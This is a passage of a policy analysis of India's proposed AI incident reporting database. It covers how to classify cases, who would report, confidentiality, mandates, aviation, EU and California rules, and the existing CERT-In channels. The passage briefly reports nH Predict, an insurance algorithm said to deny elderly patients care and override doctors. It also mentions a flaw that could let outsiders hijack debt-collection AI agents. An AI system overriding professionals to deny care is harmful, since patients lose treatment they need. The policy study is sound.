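Public sources provide enough information to meet all seven mandatory criteria, though three of them require judgement. The record would therefore pass as complete without showing when the exposure began, how many people it affected or whether anyone copied the data. The number of people can't be reliably worked out from the number of accounts, since one borrower may have several. Only some of the accounts contained identity cards and full credit reports.

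CreditNirvana (2026) announced in October that its latest products complete 60–70% of collection cases without human intervention. The autonomy entry in a record of the exposure can't use this figure, because it is a marketing claim about software launched four months after the fix.

The table omits one of the OECD's optional criteria, the steps to reproduce an incident. These steps would help other developers test their own products after a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, but they could help an attacker exploit a security flaw. The database would therefore have to keep this field private, at least until every affected company had fixed the problem.

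### AI incident or ordinary breach?

Bureau of AI classes the case as an incident, which on its reading of the OECD's terms means an AI system led to actual harm. One could dispute both that actual harm occurred and that an AI system led to it.

David found no report that anyone besides Zveare had used the flaws. But a borrower whose credit report and identity card were accessible to strangers has arguably lost some privacy, even if no criminal looked at them. This is a reasonable basis for calling the exposure a harm, though a weaker one than evidence of fraud.

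The AI system's role is harder to establish. David, a security engineer, says the AI was new but the bugs were not. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a model malfunctioned or made a bad decision, and a debt-collection firm with human callers could have made the same mistakes as this AI company and exposed the same credit reports.

One consequence was specific to AI, however. According to Bureau of AI, one of the flaws could have let an outsider take control of the platform's AI agents and run campaigns with them. An intruder at a conventional call centre might steal its files but couldn't easily direct its staff to call borrowers. Nobody is known to have taken control of the agents, so in the OECD's terms this would be a hazard. The whole case is probably best described as an ordinary data breach that also created an AI hazard.

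The classification would greatly affect the database's totals. There are more than 400 exposed accounts for every food-card application that Telangana's officials approved after re-verification, yet an algorithm played a much more direct part in the Telangana cases. If CreditNirvana were counted, it would dominate any chart of people affected by AI failures in India. Leaving it out would also be a mistake, because other companies that use AI agents may have similar weaknesses.

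The OECD's list of links has no good option for this. "Human error" comes closest, but it would put a basic security mistake in the same category as a model trained on flawed data. India could add a seventh option for cases where an AI system held the exposed data or was open to takeover but didn't cause the failure. Analysts could then include these cases when they study the security of AI companies and exclude them when they count harmful decisions by AI systems. This would partly meet DSCI's request to separate AI incidents from cybersecurity incidents, without forcing whoever submits a report to decide which kind it is.

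## Who would report, and whether they would have to

Sood's office wants reports from public bodies, private entities, researchers and civil society organisations, according to Asia Insurance Post. MeitY's committee would also accept reports from individuals. They would ask so many people because nobody sees a whole incident. For example, a borrower knows that a bank refused her loan, but perhaps only the software's developer knows that an update went wrong the week before.

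*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of nine American industries, cites an emergency-room study in which healthcare staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers helped find others.

### What each group can see, and what it risks

A public body such as a welfare office knows whom it turned away, what complaints it received and how often its staff overruled the software, but it may not know why the software failed. Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha (2025) raised this problem in *Comments and recommendations to the Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, written for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. Responding to the January 2025 plan to make public bodies report, they pointed out that these bodies often deploy systems that someone else developed.

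An agency that reported an incident could find out whether other states had the same trouble with the same supplier. But it would risk embarrassment and lawsuits, and the official who has to file the report may be the one who approved the purchase.

Private companies hold the best technical evidence. A developer has logs and version histories, and may see one fault recur across many customers. But companies also miss failures. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives an example from 5G networks, where AI helps to direct radio signals towards users. If engineers train a model mostly on data from people along one diagonal path through a square area, then test it on data from the same path, the model passes, but people elsewhere in the square get a worse signal. The operator sees nothing wrong, and a customer with a poor signal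 has no reason to suspect AI, so neither would file a report.

Agarwal and Nene write that even when operators notice a failure, they are often reluctant to disclose it for commercial and reputational reasons. The main benefit of a shared database is that a company can learn from its competitors' failures, but it could do that without reporting its own.

The committee lists incentives for voluntary safeguards in general, such as government certification, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules), but ties none of them to incident reporting. In the CeRAI paper, Raju and Ravindran suggest a public leaderboard for contributors and credits for companies that resolve incidents well. The credits seem more promising, because few companies would want to be publicly ranked first for reporting failures.

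Employees may know about a failure before anyone else. Press accounts don't list them among the white paper's four groups, though they could report as individuals under the Guidelines. Raju and Ravindran propose letting whistleblowers report through a closed channel. Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026) describes a report that calls for whistleblower protection and legal protection for researchers. One of the report's concerns is that Indian rules require permanent metadata in AI-generated content. A whistleblower who used AI to redact a document might therefore leave a trace in the file.

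Researchers can test a system many times and compare how it treats different groups. They can publish their findings, but they risk legal action from the company whose product they tested. Their evidence may also be incomplete. When Raju and Ravindran tried harmful prompts on a model, it flagged the query as a policy violation and obscured the harmful content, so the screen didn't show what had happened. They concluded that the database's staff would need the deployer's logs to verify such a report.

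Civil society organisations hear from many people with the same problem, so they can connect cases that look isolated to the offices handling them. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database already come from civil society, according to Wei and Heim. An official record would give these organisations' findings more weight with ministries. But an organisation that relies on a department for data or access may hesitate to report it. Mohandas and her colleagues asked for the database to be open to researchers and civil society, and ten months later the white paper named both groups as sources of reports.

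Individuals know more about the harm than anyone else who might report it, but they often can't identify its cause. Many don't realise that the software they use contains an AI model, as Raju and Ravindran point out. The CeRAI paper has the most practical proposals for helping individuals report: WhatsApp, toll-free voice lines, regional languages, and local helpers for people such as elderly pensioners whom a facial recognition system fails to verify. It also predicts some false or irrelevant reports and recommends public guidance to reduce them. A person who reports has to disclose private details about her health or debts, sometimes while still depending on the office that wronged her.

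### Reporting without the threat of penalties

Like the January 2025 subcommittee, the Guidelines committee wants confidential reporting "without the threat of penalties". This could mean only that a company faces no penalty for filing a report or for failing to file one. It could also mean that regulators won't punish the company for the harm it reports, which would be a much larger concession. The rest of the Guidelines support the narrower meaning. The committee wants regulators to be able to enforce existing law whenever the use of an AI system breaks it, and lets each sector regulator choose its enforcement strategy. It notes that a Reserve Bank of India (RBI) committee recommended a "tolerant" stance towards first-time or one-off errors in finance, but doesn't require one. A lender that reported a discriminatory credit model could therefore still face action over the discrimination.

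Sood's office also expects the database to support the "accountability of AI platforms" and targeted regulatory intervention, according to Askwiki's *Tech Ticker* (2026). Those aims are hard to reconcile with a no-penalty promise. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. If reporting is voluntary and the regulator can fine companies for what they disclose, many will not report.

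Reporting may not stay voluntary for companies. The committee expects some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matures, with sector regulators enforcing them. It doesn't say whether incident reporting would be one of them.

### A record but no remedy

If a bank wrongly refused someone a loan and she reported it to the database, analysts could compare her case with others, but nobody would have to reconsider her application. She would have to complain to the bank for that. The committee wants every organisation that deploys AI to run a grievance system "separate from the AI Incidents Database".

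Reporting to the database would remain voluntary, but the committee recommends that the government mandate grievance systems, which should be easy to find, work in several languages and respond within a reasonable time.

The separation is sensible because resolving a complaint means identifying the company and deciding whether it was at fault, which a no-blame database is supposed to avoid. If any report could turn into a claim for compensation, companies would have another reason not to file.

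But this separation means that a harmed person would have to tell her story twice, and reporting to the database would do nothing for her. Bismillah Bee spent years trying to recover her food card, and it's hard to see why she would also have filled in a form that couldn't help her get it back. The database could also lack evidence, because the committee asks companies to analyse the complaints they receive and improve their products, but doesn't ask them to share the information. These complaints are probably the largest source of evidence about everyday AI harms in India. One remedy would be a box on the complaint form that people could tick to send an anonymised copy to the database.

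Raju and Ravindran propose linking reports more closely to remedies through a grievance process. It would start with the organisation concerned and allow an appeal to the national level, with independent review by qualified people. One of their examples is nH Predict, an algorithm used to manage American insurance claims, which they say denied necessary care to elderly people and overrode doctors' recommendations. They want a rapid, mandatory response in such cases, including immediate restrictions on the algorithm and reimbursement. These remedies would give patients a good reason to report but insurers a good reason not to.

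### Whether confidentiality would hold

Although a protocol can bind the people who run the database, it can't by itself stop a court, a regulator or a member of the public from seeking a report, and the Guidelines don't propose a law that would.

Regulators would have the easiest access to reports. The committee would let them run some of the local databases, so a bank might be reporting to the RBI, which can also fine it. The CeRAI paper proposes only limited anonymity. It recommends removing the names of the reporter and the responsible organisation before publishing an incident, but sending a note about it to the relevant regulator. The regulator would identify liabilities, which may mean fining the organisation or taking the system out of use. Under the proposal, the organisation should also post an alert about the incident on its own website, so readers could often match the alert to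 the anonymous entry.

MeitY's committee also suggests that law enforcement agencies could help decide how to use incident reports in risk frameworks for sensitive sectors. This wouldn't let them prosecute anyone on the basis of a report, but companies would want that limit in writing.

Indian courts can generally order people and organisations to produce relevant documents, and an administrative promise of confidentiality would offer weak protection against such an order. Raju and Ravindran list judges, lawyers, and potential plaintiffs and defendants among the database's users, and hope documented incidents will help clarify liability. This would help people who have suffered harm, but a company that expected its report to appear in a lawsuit would consult its lawyers before filing it.

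The Right to Information Act of 2005 is a particular concern for public bodies because it lets citizens request the records that public authorities hold. The Act exempts commercial secrets whose release would harm a company's competitive position, but officials can release even those if the public interest is strong enough. A report about a welfare algorithm that wrongly cut off thousands of families would make a good case for release. California's legislature exempted AI incident reports from the state's public records law. India could do the same, but a blanket exemption would keep reports of government failures from the journalists and lawyers most likely to act on them. It would be better to protect private companies' voluntary reports and give public bodies less secrecy.

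### The case for compulsion

Raju and Ravindran argue that voluntary reporting isn't enough. They surveyed seven existing databases, found that none could require AI organisations to report, and blamed this for under-reporting. They want reporting to be mandatory for developers and deployers of high-risk public AI systems, and for organisations that use AI in their daily operations. They also want legislation requiring all AI providers to disclose the risks and incidents associated with their datasets, models and services.

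It is unclear who would have to report. The paper's list of recommendations would require reports from companies that use AI in their daily operations, which would include a restaurant with a booking chatbot. But the paper's more detailed description of the process makes reporting mandatory only for high-risk or "unacceptable" systems and voluntary for the rest. The paper acknowledges that India has no classification of AI systems by risk, so someone would have to write one before companies could know whether they had to report.

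One proposal would phase the system in, starting with a closed group of developers and trusted organisations and perhaps one or two uses of AI in a sector such as healthcare. Mandatory reporting would come next, followed by voluntary reports and then reports from citizens. MeitY's committee instead envisions starting with voluntary measures and developing binding rules from them.

Agarwal and Nene reach a similar conclusion for telecoms. They find that Indian law covers cybersecurity and data breaches but not failures such as biased or deteriorating network models, and they want mandatory reporting of high-risk failures, with the data anonymised. Agarwal gives this as a personal view. So two members of the Guidelines committee, including its chairman, have argued for mandatory reporting in their own papers, while the committee as a whole recommended a voluntary system without explaining the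 difference.

Independent databases publish what people send them, and companies gain little by contributing, so the databases' poor coverage doesn't show that companies would also ignore an official system that kept reports confidential. Wei and Heim's review is a better argument for government involvement, since eight of the nine industries it covered had reporting systems beyond independent databases, but some of those systems were voluntary.

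The stronger argument for mandatory reporting is that under a voluntary system, a careful company that reports its failures looks worse than a careless competitor that hides them. Requiring both to report removes that disadvantage, at least if someone checks compliance.

### The case for starting with voluntary reports

Opponents of a mandate reply that companies conceal whatever they might be punished for. A legal duty does little to change this when outsiders can't see the failure. A company might also avoid examining its own systems closely, since it can't report what it hasn't found. In the 5G example, a reporting duty would have achieved nothing unless the operator also had to test its service across the whole area.

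Another objection is that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and lead to the collection of unnecessary information. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, raises this concern about a proposed US database in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, but it applies at least as much to Indian start-ups without compliance departments. It applies most to the CeRAI paper's broader wording and much less to a duty that covers only serious harm.

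MeitY's committee also argues that voluntary measures can provide evidence for later binding rules. This is reasonable as long as companies take part. If they don't, the government will have little evidence of harm and may conclude that it doesn't need a mandate, even though the lack of reports is a reason for one. A date for reviewing participation would reduce this risk, but the committee sets none for the database.

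Neither approach makes it easy to get companies to disclose. An international roundtable found that effective incentives for disclosure are difficult to create, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

### What aviation suggests

Aviation is the usual example of no-blame reporting. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes run by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for groups including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers.

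NASA runs the best-known American system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, so crews can report to an organisation that has no power over their licences. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection excludes accidents and crimes. Airlines and other operators must separately notify government investigators of accidents.

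Aviation law requires notice of the worst events, and voluntary reports mostly supply information about errors and near misses, so aviation is not a precedent for a purely voluntary system. Its no-penalty promise is also much more precise than the one in the Guidelines, because a pilot can find out in advance what the waiver covers, when it expires and who will read the report.

Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7%, which again shows the value of having several kinds of reporter. But these collisions rarely get anyone into trouble. A company that has to admit its hiring software rejected qualified women has much more to lose, so India shouldn't expect a reporting rate near 91%.

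The comparison is also limited because a waiver is valuable to pilots for sparing them a real penalty, while Indian companies have much less reason to seek one if regulators rarely act on AI failures. Enforcement and voluntary reporting can therefore support each other, provided that they don't draw on the same reports.

Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for separate goals. Companies and their staff could report in confidence to a body that only studies failures, while citizens could use another channel that might lead to an audit by a regulator. In India, the confidential channel would suit near misses and minor faults. Public bodies and large companies would have a legal duty to report deaths, serious injuries and large-scale wrongful exclusion from services, and the law should penalise them for concealing such events. An organisation that reported promptly might still be liable for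 the harm, but would be better off than one that hid it.

### Binding rules in the EU and California

By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates that covered general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. China's 2023 regulation requires generative AI providers to give users a way to report problems. Providers must also report illegal content to the government, so the regulation is partly a tool for controlling speech. California was still considering a bill then, and enacted SB 53 that September.

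The table compares California's law with Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as the legislators originally adopted them.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | "Critical safety incidents", such as catastrophic harm, or death or injury after a developer loses control of a model |
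| Deadline | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for widespread breaches or infrastructure disruption | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalty | Set by member states | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| Date of application | 2 August 2026 in the original text; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules | 1 January 2026 |

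The Commission's proposal would delay many of the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest, so Article 73 may apply later than the date in the original text.

Telangana's welfare system would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. But the duty to report would fall mainly on the software's provider, not on the welfare department that cancelled the food cards. SB 53 wouldn't cover the case, since it deals with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

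The CeRAI paper's mandate is closer to the European rule, but it would bind deployers as well as developers. That suits India better, because a government department may be the only organisation that knows a family lost its rations. India would still need its own list of high-risk uses, and welfare eligibility would be a good first entry.

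## How a report would travel and who would run the system

A filed report has to reach people who can compare it with others. MeitY's committee wants a federated design, in which a central system would query local databases that share a schema and collect data from them. For example, the RBI might hold banking incidents and the insurance regulator might hold insurance incidents.

The central system would be useful because one fault can affect several sectors. If a software company sells the same faulty scoring model to a bank and an insurer, each regulator sees only part of the problem.

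The committee mentions querying and collecting together, but they have different consequences. If the central system queried the RBI's database, it might request only the number of lending incidents that followed a software update, so borrowers' details would stay with the RBI. If it collected copies of the records, national analysts could spot a supplier that appears in several sectors, but an attacker could also steal a great deal of sensitive information from one place. A reasonable compromise would be to collect a short record of every incident, including the supplier's name, and query the local databases for the rest.

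The committee doesn't say who would authorise a local database, how often the central system would collect from it, or whether its keeper would have to cooperate. Even with a shared schema, keepers could judge incidents differently. The RBI might rate a thousand wrongly refused loans as serious while the insurance regulator rated a thousand wrongly refused claims as ordinary. In the CeRAI paper, Raju and Ravindran propose a similar federation but add an ombudsman to set one procedure for all the local databases and audit the results.

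Some Indian sectors have no regulator. In those sectors, the proposal would involve the relevant government department, once it is clear whether the matter belongs to a state or to the national government. This could cause trouble in a case like Telangana's, where the state might end up keeping the records about its own welfare algorithm.

### One report through six stages

The CeRAI paper describes six stages for handling a report, a process the Guidelines don't cover. Suppose a bank updates its credit model, and the new version treats a blank "employer" field as unemployment. It starts rejecting shopkeepers and other self-employed people who could easily repay their loans. The table shows what would happen to a report about this model. Raju and Ravindran use N, M and K for time limits to be set later.

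| Stage | Who acts | Output | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | The bank, a customer, a consumer group, or software that scans news and court filings | A suspected incident | None |
| Reporting | Whoever noticed the problem | A completed form and an ID for the reporter | Not set, but should follow existing law |
| Assessment | An incident analyst, an editor and a managing editor | A checked, classified and anonymised entry with its own ID | None |
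| Publication and notification | The incident team, partly through automatic messages | A public entry, an acknowledgement to the reporter, and an incident note to the bank and the RBI | N days for the acknowledgement |
| Response | The bank | An alert on its website and a response note to the RBI and the incident team | M days for the alert, M + K days for the note |
| Resolution | The incident team and the RBI | A closed case, with terms for reopening it | None |

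In this example, a consumer group notices that the bank has turned down several self-employed members and reports the problem through the online portal or by WhatsApp. Raju and Ravindran want firm reporting deadlines and suggest borrowing them from existing law, such as the 72 hours they cite for breaches of personal data. A 72-hour limit works for a data breach, but there is no obvious deadline for reporting a credit model that is inaccurate for shopkeepers.

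An analyst then checks whether the report is true and whether the problem is continuing. Under the description of this stage, the group doesn't have to supply a verifiable source, but the draft form requires images or videos if the press hasn't covered the incident. The more lenient rule is better because a rejected applicant may have only a two-line text message from the bank.

Next, the analyst would sort the incident by type of risk and harm, and rate its impact and severity. A model that makes wrong decisions on a wide scale would have a "high" impact, the second-highest of four levels. Severity has five levels, but the paper gives thresholds only for physical harm, and one of those levels runs from 100 deaths to a million. Analysts would need a similar scale for financial harm before they could rank the lending case against others.

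Raju and Ravindran want analysts to put the most severe cases first, even when the evidence is thin. This makes sense for a fault that is still causing people to be refused loans every day. But they also count the "veracity" of a report towards its severity, so a weak source could lower a case's priority. To handle large numbers of reports, they suggest using AI to classify incidents and detect fake evidence. They also criticise the OECD monitor because its language models are prone to mislabelling incidents, so human analysts would presumably have to check the Indian system's labels.

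An editor removes the names of the consumer group and the bank, and a managing editor approves the entry. The group receives an acknowledgement only after that approval. It could wait through the whole assessment, which has no time limit, without knowing whether anyone had read its report. According to the paper, CERT-In acknowledges reports of cybersecurity incidents within two working days. The AI database could easily do the same when a report arrives.

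The bank and the RBI receive the incident note when the entry is published. This timing seems wrong, because the bank may get its first formal notice of the accusation when the public can already read it. Even an anonymous entry about a security flaw like CreditNirvana's could alert attackers before the company fixes it.

In its response note, the bank explains the cause, the cost and what it did in response. It might retrain the model, redesign the system around it, change its own procedures or stop using the model. Raju and Ravindran propose setting the deadline according to the harm. They contrast the insurance algorithm nH Predict with YouTube's recommendation algorithm. Researchers found that the latter amplified harmful content, but Raju and Ravindran would let the company change it gradually. The lending model is closer to the insurance case, since people lose access to a service for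 as long as the model runs.

Finally, the incident team would review the bank's note and agree with the RBI on the terms for closing the case. The bank might have to flag the faulty model, and could use it again after repairing it. A communications team would pass the lessons on to other developers and lenders. Every quarter, experts would look for trends across all the incidents and publish a summary.

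### Where a report could go wrong

One lending fault could easily produce several entries. A consumer group might use the national portal, a rejected borrower might report to the RBI's database, the bank might report to both, and the incident team's software might pick up a newspaper article. The CeRAI paper's form is supposed to flag similar reports, but it could catch these duplicates only by searching every local database. The borrower might also describe a refused loan without mentioning an AI model. Raju and Ravindran would give each responsible organisation a unique ID, which would help staff match the reports.

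Staff would also need a rule for what counts as one incident. Forty refusals at one bank caused by the same faulty update should probably be a single incident with forty reports attached. If a second bank used the same model, two linked incidents would be better, because each bank would have to fix its own system.

The bank might argue that the rejected shopkeepers were poor credit risks. An analyst couldn't settle this without the loan applications and the model's logs, which the bank holds, and neither the CeRAI paper nor the Guidelines gives the analyst legal power to demand them. The response note has a space for the bank's account, but by then the entry is public. Giving the bank a short time to reply before publication would be fairer. If the bank and the consumer group still disagreed, the team could publish the entry marked as disputed, so that a company couldn't block an entry by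 denying the claims.

Personal data are another problem, since loan files contain incomes, addresses and identity numbers. Raju and Ravindran define anonymisation as irreversible and want data used only for stated purposes. Yet in their template for the response note, they ask for the names and number of the people affected. The RBI might need the names to check that the bank had contacted the right customers, but the incident team could work with a count by district and occupation. Even these details can identify someone if only one shopkeeper applied at a small village branch.

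The RBI might also decline to share its records, perhaps because banks had supplied them in confidence or because it was investigating one of them. The Guidelines would give the central system the technical ability to query a local database, but they don't give the central system's operator a right to an answer. If the RBI refused, national analysts would see few banking incidents and couldn't tell whether the banks were careful or the RBI was withholding records.

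Raju and Ravindran describe a similar problem with regional reporting. If an AI application serves ten regions and only four or five report incidents, the data misrepresent the harm. The central system should at least show which local databases have supplied records, and when.

### Classified entries and public access

MeitY's committee wants the database to include classified intelligence on AI-enabled disinformation, cyberattacks and "hybrid threats", meaning hostile campaigns that combine several methods. Officials would have to transmit and store this material securely. Including it could help them find connections that neither an intelligence agency nor the organisation reporting an incident would discover alone. For example, a bank might report that a criminal cloned a director's voice when an intelligence agency is already tracking a foreign group that uses the same recording.

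But the public can't read a classified entry, and related records could become secret too. If an analyst linked the bank's report to the intelligence file, the link itself might be secret, and the bank could lose access to part of its own case. Anyone who worked on these entries would need a security clearance. That would complicate staffing the CeRAI paper's incident team, which would draw on journalists, fact-checkers and outside researchers.

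Officials could also use classification to hide embarrassing failures. If a police facial recognition system identified the wrong man, the department might argue that publishing the case would help criminals evade the system. The argument might sometimes be right, so someone outside the department should be able to review it. The Guidelines don't say who could classify an entry or challenge its classification.

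Keeping the classified material in a separate database would avoid most of these difficulties. Security agencies could read the ordinary incident reports and send back warnings that didn't reveal their sources. A federated design suits this arrangement because the classified database could be one that the central system isn't allowed to query freely.

The committee describes the system as a source of insight for policymakers. It doesn't promise public access to the rest of the database, or say whether journalists, researchers, companies or the people who filed the reports could read the records.

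Raju and Ravindran propose a more open system, with a public portal of anonymised entries and role-based access to everything else. They don't specify which roles could see which fields, though, and most of the disagreements would be about that. An academic studying biased lending would want to know which supplier made the model. The supplier would object, and a rival bank about to buy the same model would have an even stronger reason to ask. One solution would be to publish the anonymised entry, let vetted researchers see the supplier's name under a confidentiality agreement, and have the RBI warn other banks directly.

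### Who would run it

The January 2025 subcommittee wanted a technical secretariat in MeitY to run the database, but the later Guidelines name no operator. The other candidates are the ombudsman or board proposed in the CeRAI paper, the IndiaAI Safety Institute and CERT-In.

| Candidate | Independence | Expertise | Legal power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical secretariat in MeitY | Low | Would depend on whom it recruited | None of its own |
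| Ombudsman or board | High in principle, but lower inside the IndiaAI Mission | Broadest, if it could fill the planned posts | None without a new law |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Low | Strongest on testing AI systems | Advisory |
| CERT-In | Low | Strong on security, weaker on bias and other harms | Strongest, because it already issues binding directions on cyber incidents |

A secretariat in MeitY would probably be the easiest to set up, but the ministry both promotes and regulates AI. The government's IndiaAI Mission is also supporting four start-ups building national AI models, partly in return for equity. If one of these models gave farmers dangerous advice about pesticides, a MeitY secretariat would have to record the failure of a product the government had helped fund. The Safety Institute would face the same conflict because it belongs to the IndiaAI Mission.

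Raju and Ravindran want an independent ombudsman, but the CeRAI paper is inconsistent about what this would mean. It also proposes a national incident board under the IndiaAI Mission, and at one point suggests that the Safety Institute could govern the whole system. A board inside the Mission would probably depend on the ministry for its money and appointments, so it wouldn't be independent in the usual sense. To be independent, it would need a law that protected its budget and members.

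The board's staffing plan is also odd. The analysts, editors and managers would work full time, but the team that builds, maintains and secures the database would be part-time. The advisory committee would be part-time too, even though it might have the authority to shut down critical services. A government is unlikely to give part-time advisers that power over a bank's payment system, and they couldn't exercise it without a clear basis in law.

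The Safety Institute could contribute more to understanding failures, because its job includes testing AI systems. Its staff might be able to work out why the lending model misread the blank field and check whether other models made the same mistake, but only if the bank or the supplier agreed to hand over a copy of the model.

CERT-In, by contrast, has a working reporting system and legal authority, but its specialists deal mainly with attacks, and the incident with the bank's lending model didn't involve one. Raju and Ravindran consider CERT-In's rules insufficient for AI incidents because the harms extend beyond conventional cyber threats. CERT-In would be a good choice to run a local database of AI security incidents, but a poor one to run the whole system.

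The choice also depends on what the database should do at each stage. Experts consulted for the CeRAI paper advised India to begin with an aggregator, which would mainly gather incidents while the country developed standards and gained experience. The operator could later become a monitor, and eventually a "controller/regulator" that made organisations resolve incidents within a fixed time.

An aggregator needs expertise more than legal power, so the Safety Institute would be a sensible first operator despite its lack of independence, but it would be much less suitable as a regulator. The planned transition from aggregator to regulator could also discourage reporting from the start, because companies would know that the body receiving their confidential reports might later be able to punish them. The government would do better to leave enforcement to the RBI and other existing regulators.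 If it did turn the database's operator into a regulator, the law should bar the operator from using earlier voluntary reports against the companies that filed them.

### Progress by December 2026

The Guidelines called for India to build the infrastructure for reporting incidents in the short term and start operating the database in the medium term. Thirteen months after the committee published this plan, the government had created the main coordinating bodies, but there was no public sign of a budget, tender or reporting portal for the database.

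A 15 February 2026 government summary of MeitY's Guidelines still listed a "national, federated AI incident reporting mechanism" among the committee's recommendations. It repeated the same two phases without adding dates. The telecom standard is useful groundwork for one sector, but it isn't a national database.

MeitY set up the coordinating group, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. Digital India's official notice, *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*, describes the group as the central body for developing and coordinating AI policy.

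The Guidelines committee wanted the PSA to chair the group. Vikaspedia's *India Establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for Unified National Strategy* lists the PSA as an ordinary member, alongside officials such as the chief economic adviser and the head of the telecoms department. The PSA's office, which called for the database in the white paper, therefore has less influence over the group than the committee intended.

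The regulators' absence is a bigger problem for a federated database. The committee had suggested including the RBI, the securities and telecom regulators and the Data Protection Board in the coordinating group, but Nadkarni reports that the government left them out. They are among the obvious candidates to keep local databases, and would have to adopt a schema, pay for staff and share records under a plan coordinated by a group they don't belong to. The group could still consult them, but consultation is weaker than the membership the committee proposed.

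MeitY formed the Technology and Policy Expert Committee at the same time. Its members include professors from IIT Madras and IIT Gandhinagar, and one of its tasks is to identify gaps in regulation, according to Tech Observer.

MeitY's secretary chairs the expert committee, and Nadkarni lists representatives of DSCI and two other industry bodies among its members. Companies' knowledge would help in designing a reporting form. But under the Guidelines, the committee would also help decide how to use incident reports from sensitive sectors, so industry representatives might advise on reports about their own member companies. The committee would need rules on conflicts of interest before it saw any confidential records.

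The Safety Institute is developing as a network. The Guidelines describe a hub-and-spoke model with a central secretariat that would work with partner institutions. CeRAI cites a May 2025 call for partners. The February 2026 summary again recommended giving the institute adequate resources, but didn't assign it the database.

Plans for a law have advanced further, though they have also been delayed. Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026) reported on 29 April that the AIGEG was set to advocate a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models and chatbots. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He wanted it to focus on safety, and deepfakes were one of his main concerns, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).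 The paper would form the foundation of India's techno-legal framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026).

On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. The consultation paper still hadn't appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models.

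The delay most affects the parts of the database that need a law. Unlike voluntary guidelines, a law could require regulators to share their records and let an operator obtain the logs of a faulty lending model. But the government could publish a schema, choose an operator and start collecting voluntary reports without a new law, while the consultation continues.

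## Reporting channels India already has

Indian organisations already have to report many of the security incidents that the proposed database would collect. CERT-In, the markets regulator SEBI and the telecoms department all require such reports, and a requirement to report personal data breaches is due to start in 2027. These rules apply only to breaches and security threats, so they usually don't cover an AI system that treats people unfairly without being attacked or leaking data. Proposals from an RBI committee and from TRAI, the telecom regulator, would fill part of this gap.

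| Channel and status | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | AI harms it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERT-In directions, in force since 2022 | Companies, service providers, data centres and government bodies | Cybersecurity incidents, including attacks on AI systems | Six hours | Bias, wrong decisions, harmful advice |
| Telecom cybersecurity rules, in force since 2024 | Telecom companies | Events that put telecom cybersecurity at risk | Six hours | Poor or unequal service |
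| SEBI portal, relaunched in August 2026 | Exchanges, brokers, funds and other regulated firms | Cybersecurity incidents | Six hours | Unsuitable investment advice, faulty trading models |
| Data protection notices, due to start in May 2027 | The organisation that decides how to use the data | Any breach of personal data | Without delay, with details in 72 hours | Wrong conclusions drawn from intact data |
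| FREE-AI framework, recommended in August 2025 | Banks, other RBI-regulated lenders and fintech companies | AI-related incidents | Not settled | Depends on the final definition |
| TRAI proposal, reported in October 2026 | Telecom companies | Serious AI failures | Not settled | Failures that TRAI doesn't consider serious |

### CERT-In's six-hour rule

CERT-In's directions of 28 April 2022 have the widest reach. They bind companies, government bodies, data centres, service providers and intermediaries such as online platforms. These organisations must report a listed incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. The twenty listed types include unauthorised access, data leaks, and attacks or suspicious activity affecting AI and machine-learning systems.

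That last type covers AI only when it is the target of an attack. A bank would have to tell CERT-In if a criminal tampered with its credit model so that it approved fake applicants, but there would be no attack to report if the bank's own software update made the model reject shopkeepers. The directions also would not have required Telangana to report the false match that made Bismillah Bee lose her food card.

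CERT-In does have two advantages that a new database would lack. Organisations must keep the logs of their computer systems for 180 days and hand them over when they report an incident or when CERT-In orders them to. (The logs might not be enough to explain a bad lending decision, though, since a company can record every login without recording why its model turned someone down.)

The other advantage is secrecy. In November 2023 the government exempted CERT-In from most of the Right to Information Act, so a company that reports to it has much less reason to fear that a journalist will obtain the report. A database run by a new secretariat in MeitY would not automatically have this protection. The exemption also makes it harder for the public to find out what CERT-In knows.

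### Breach notices under the data protection law

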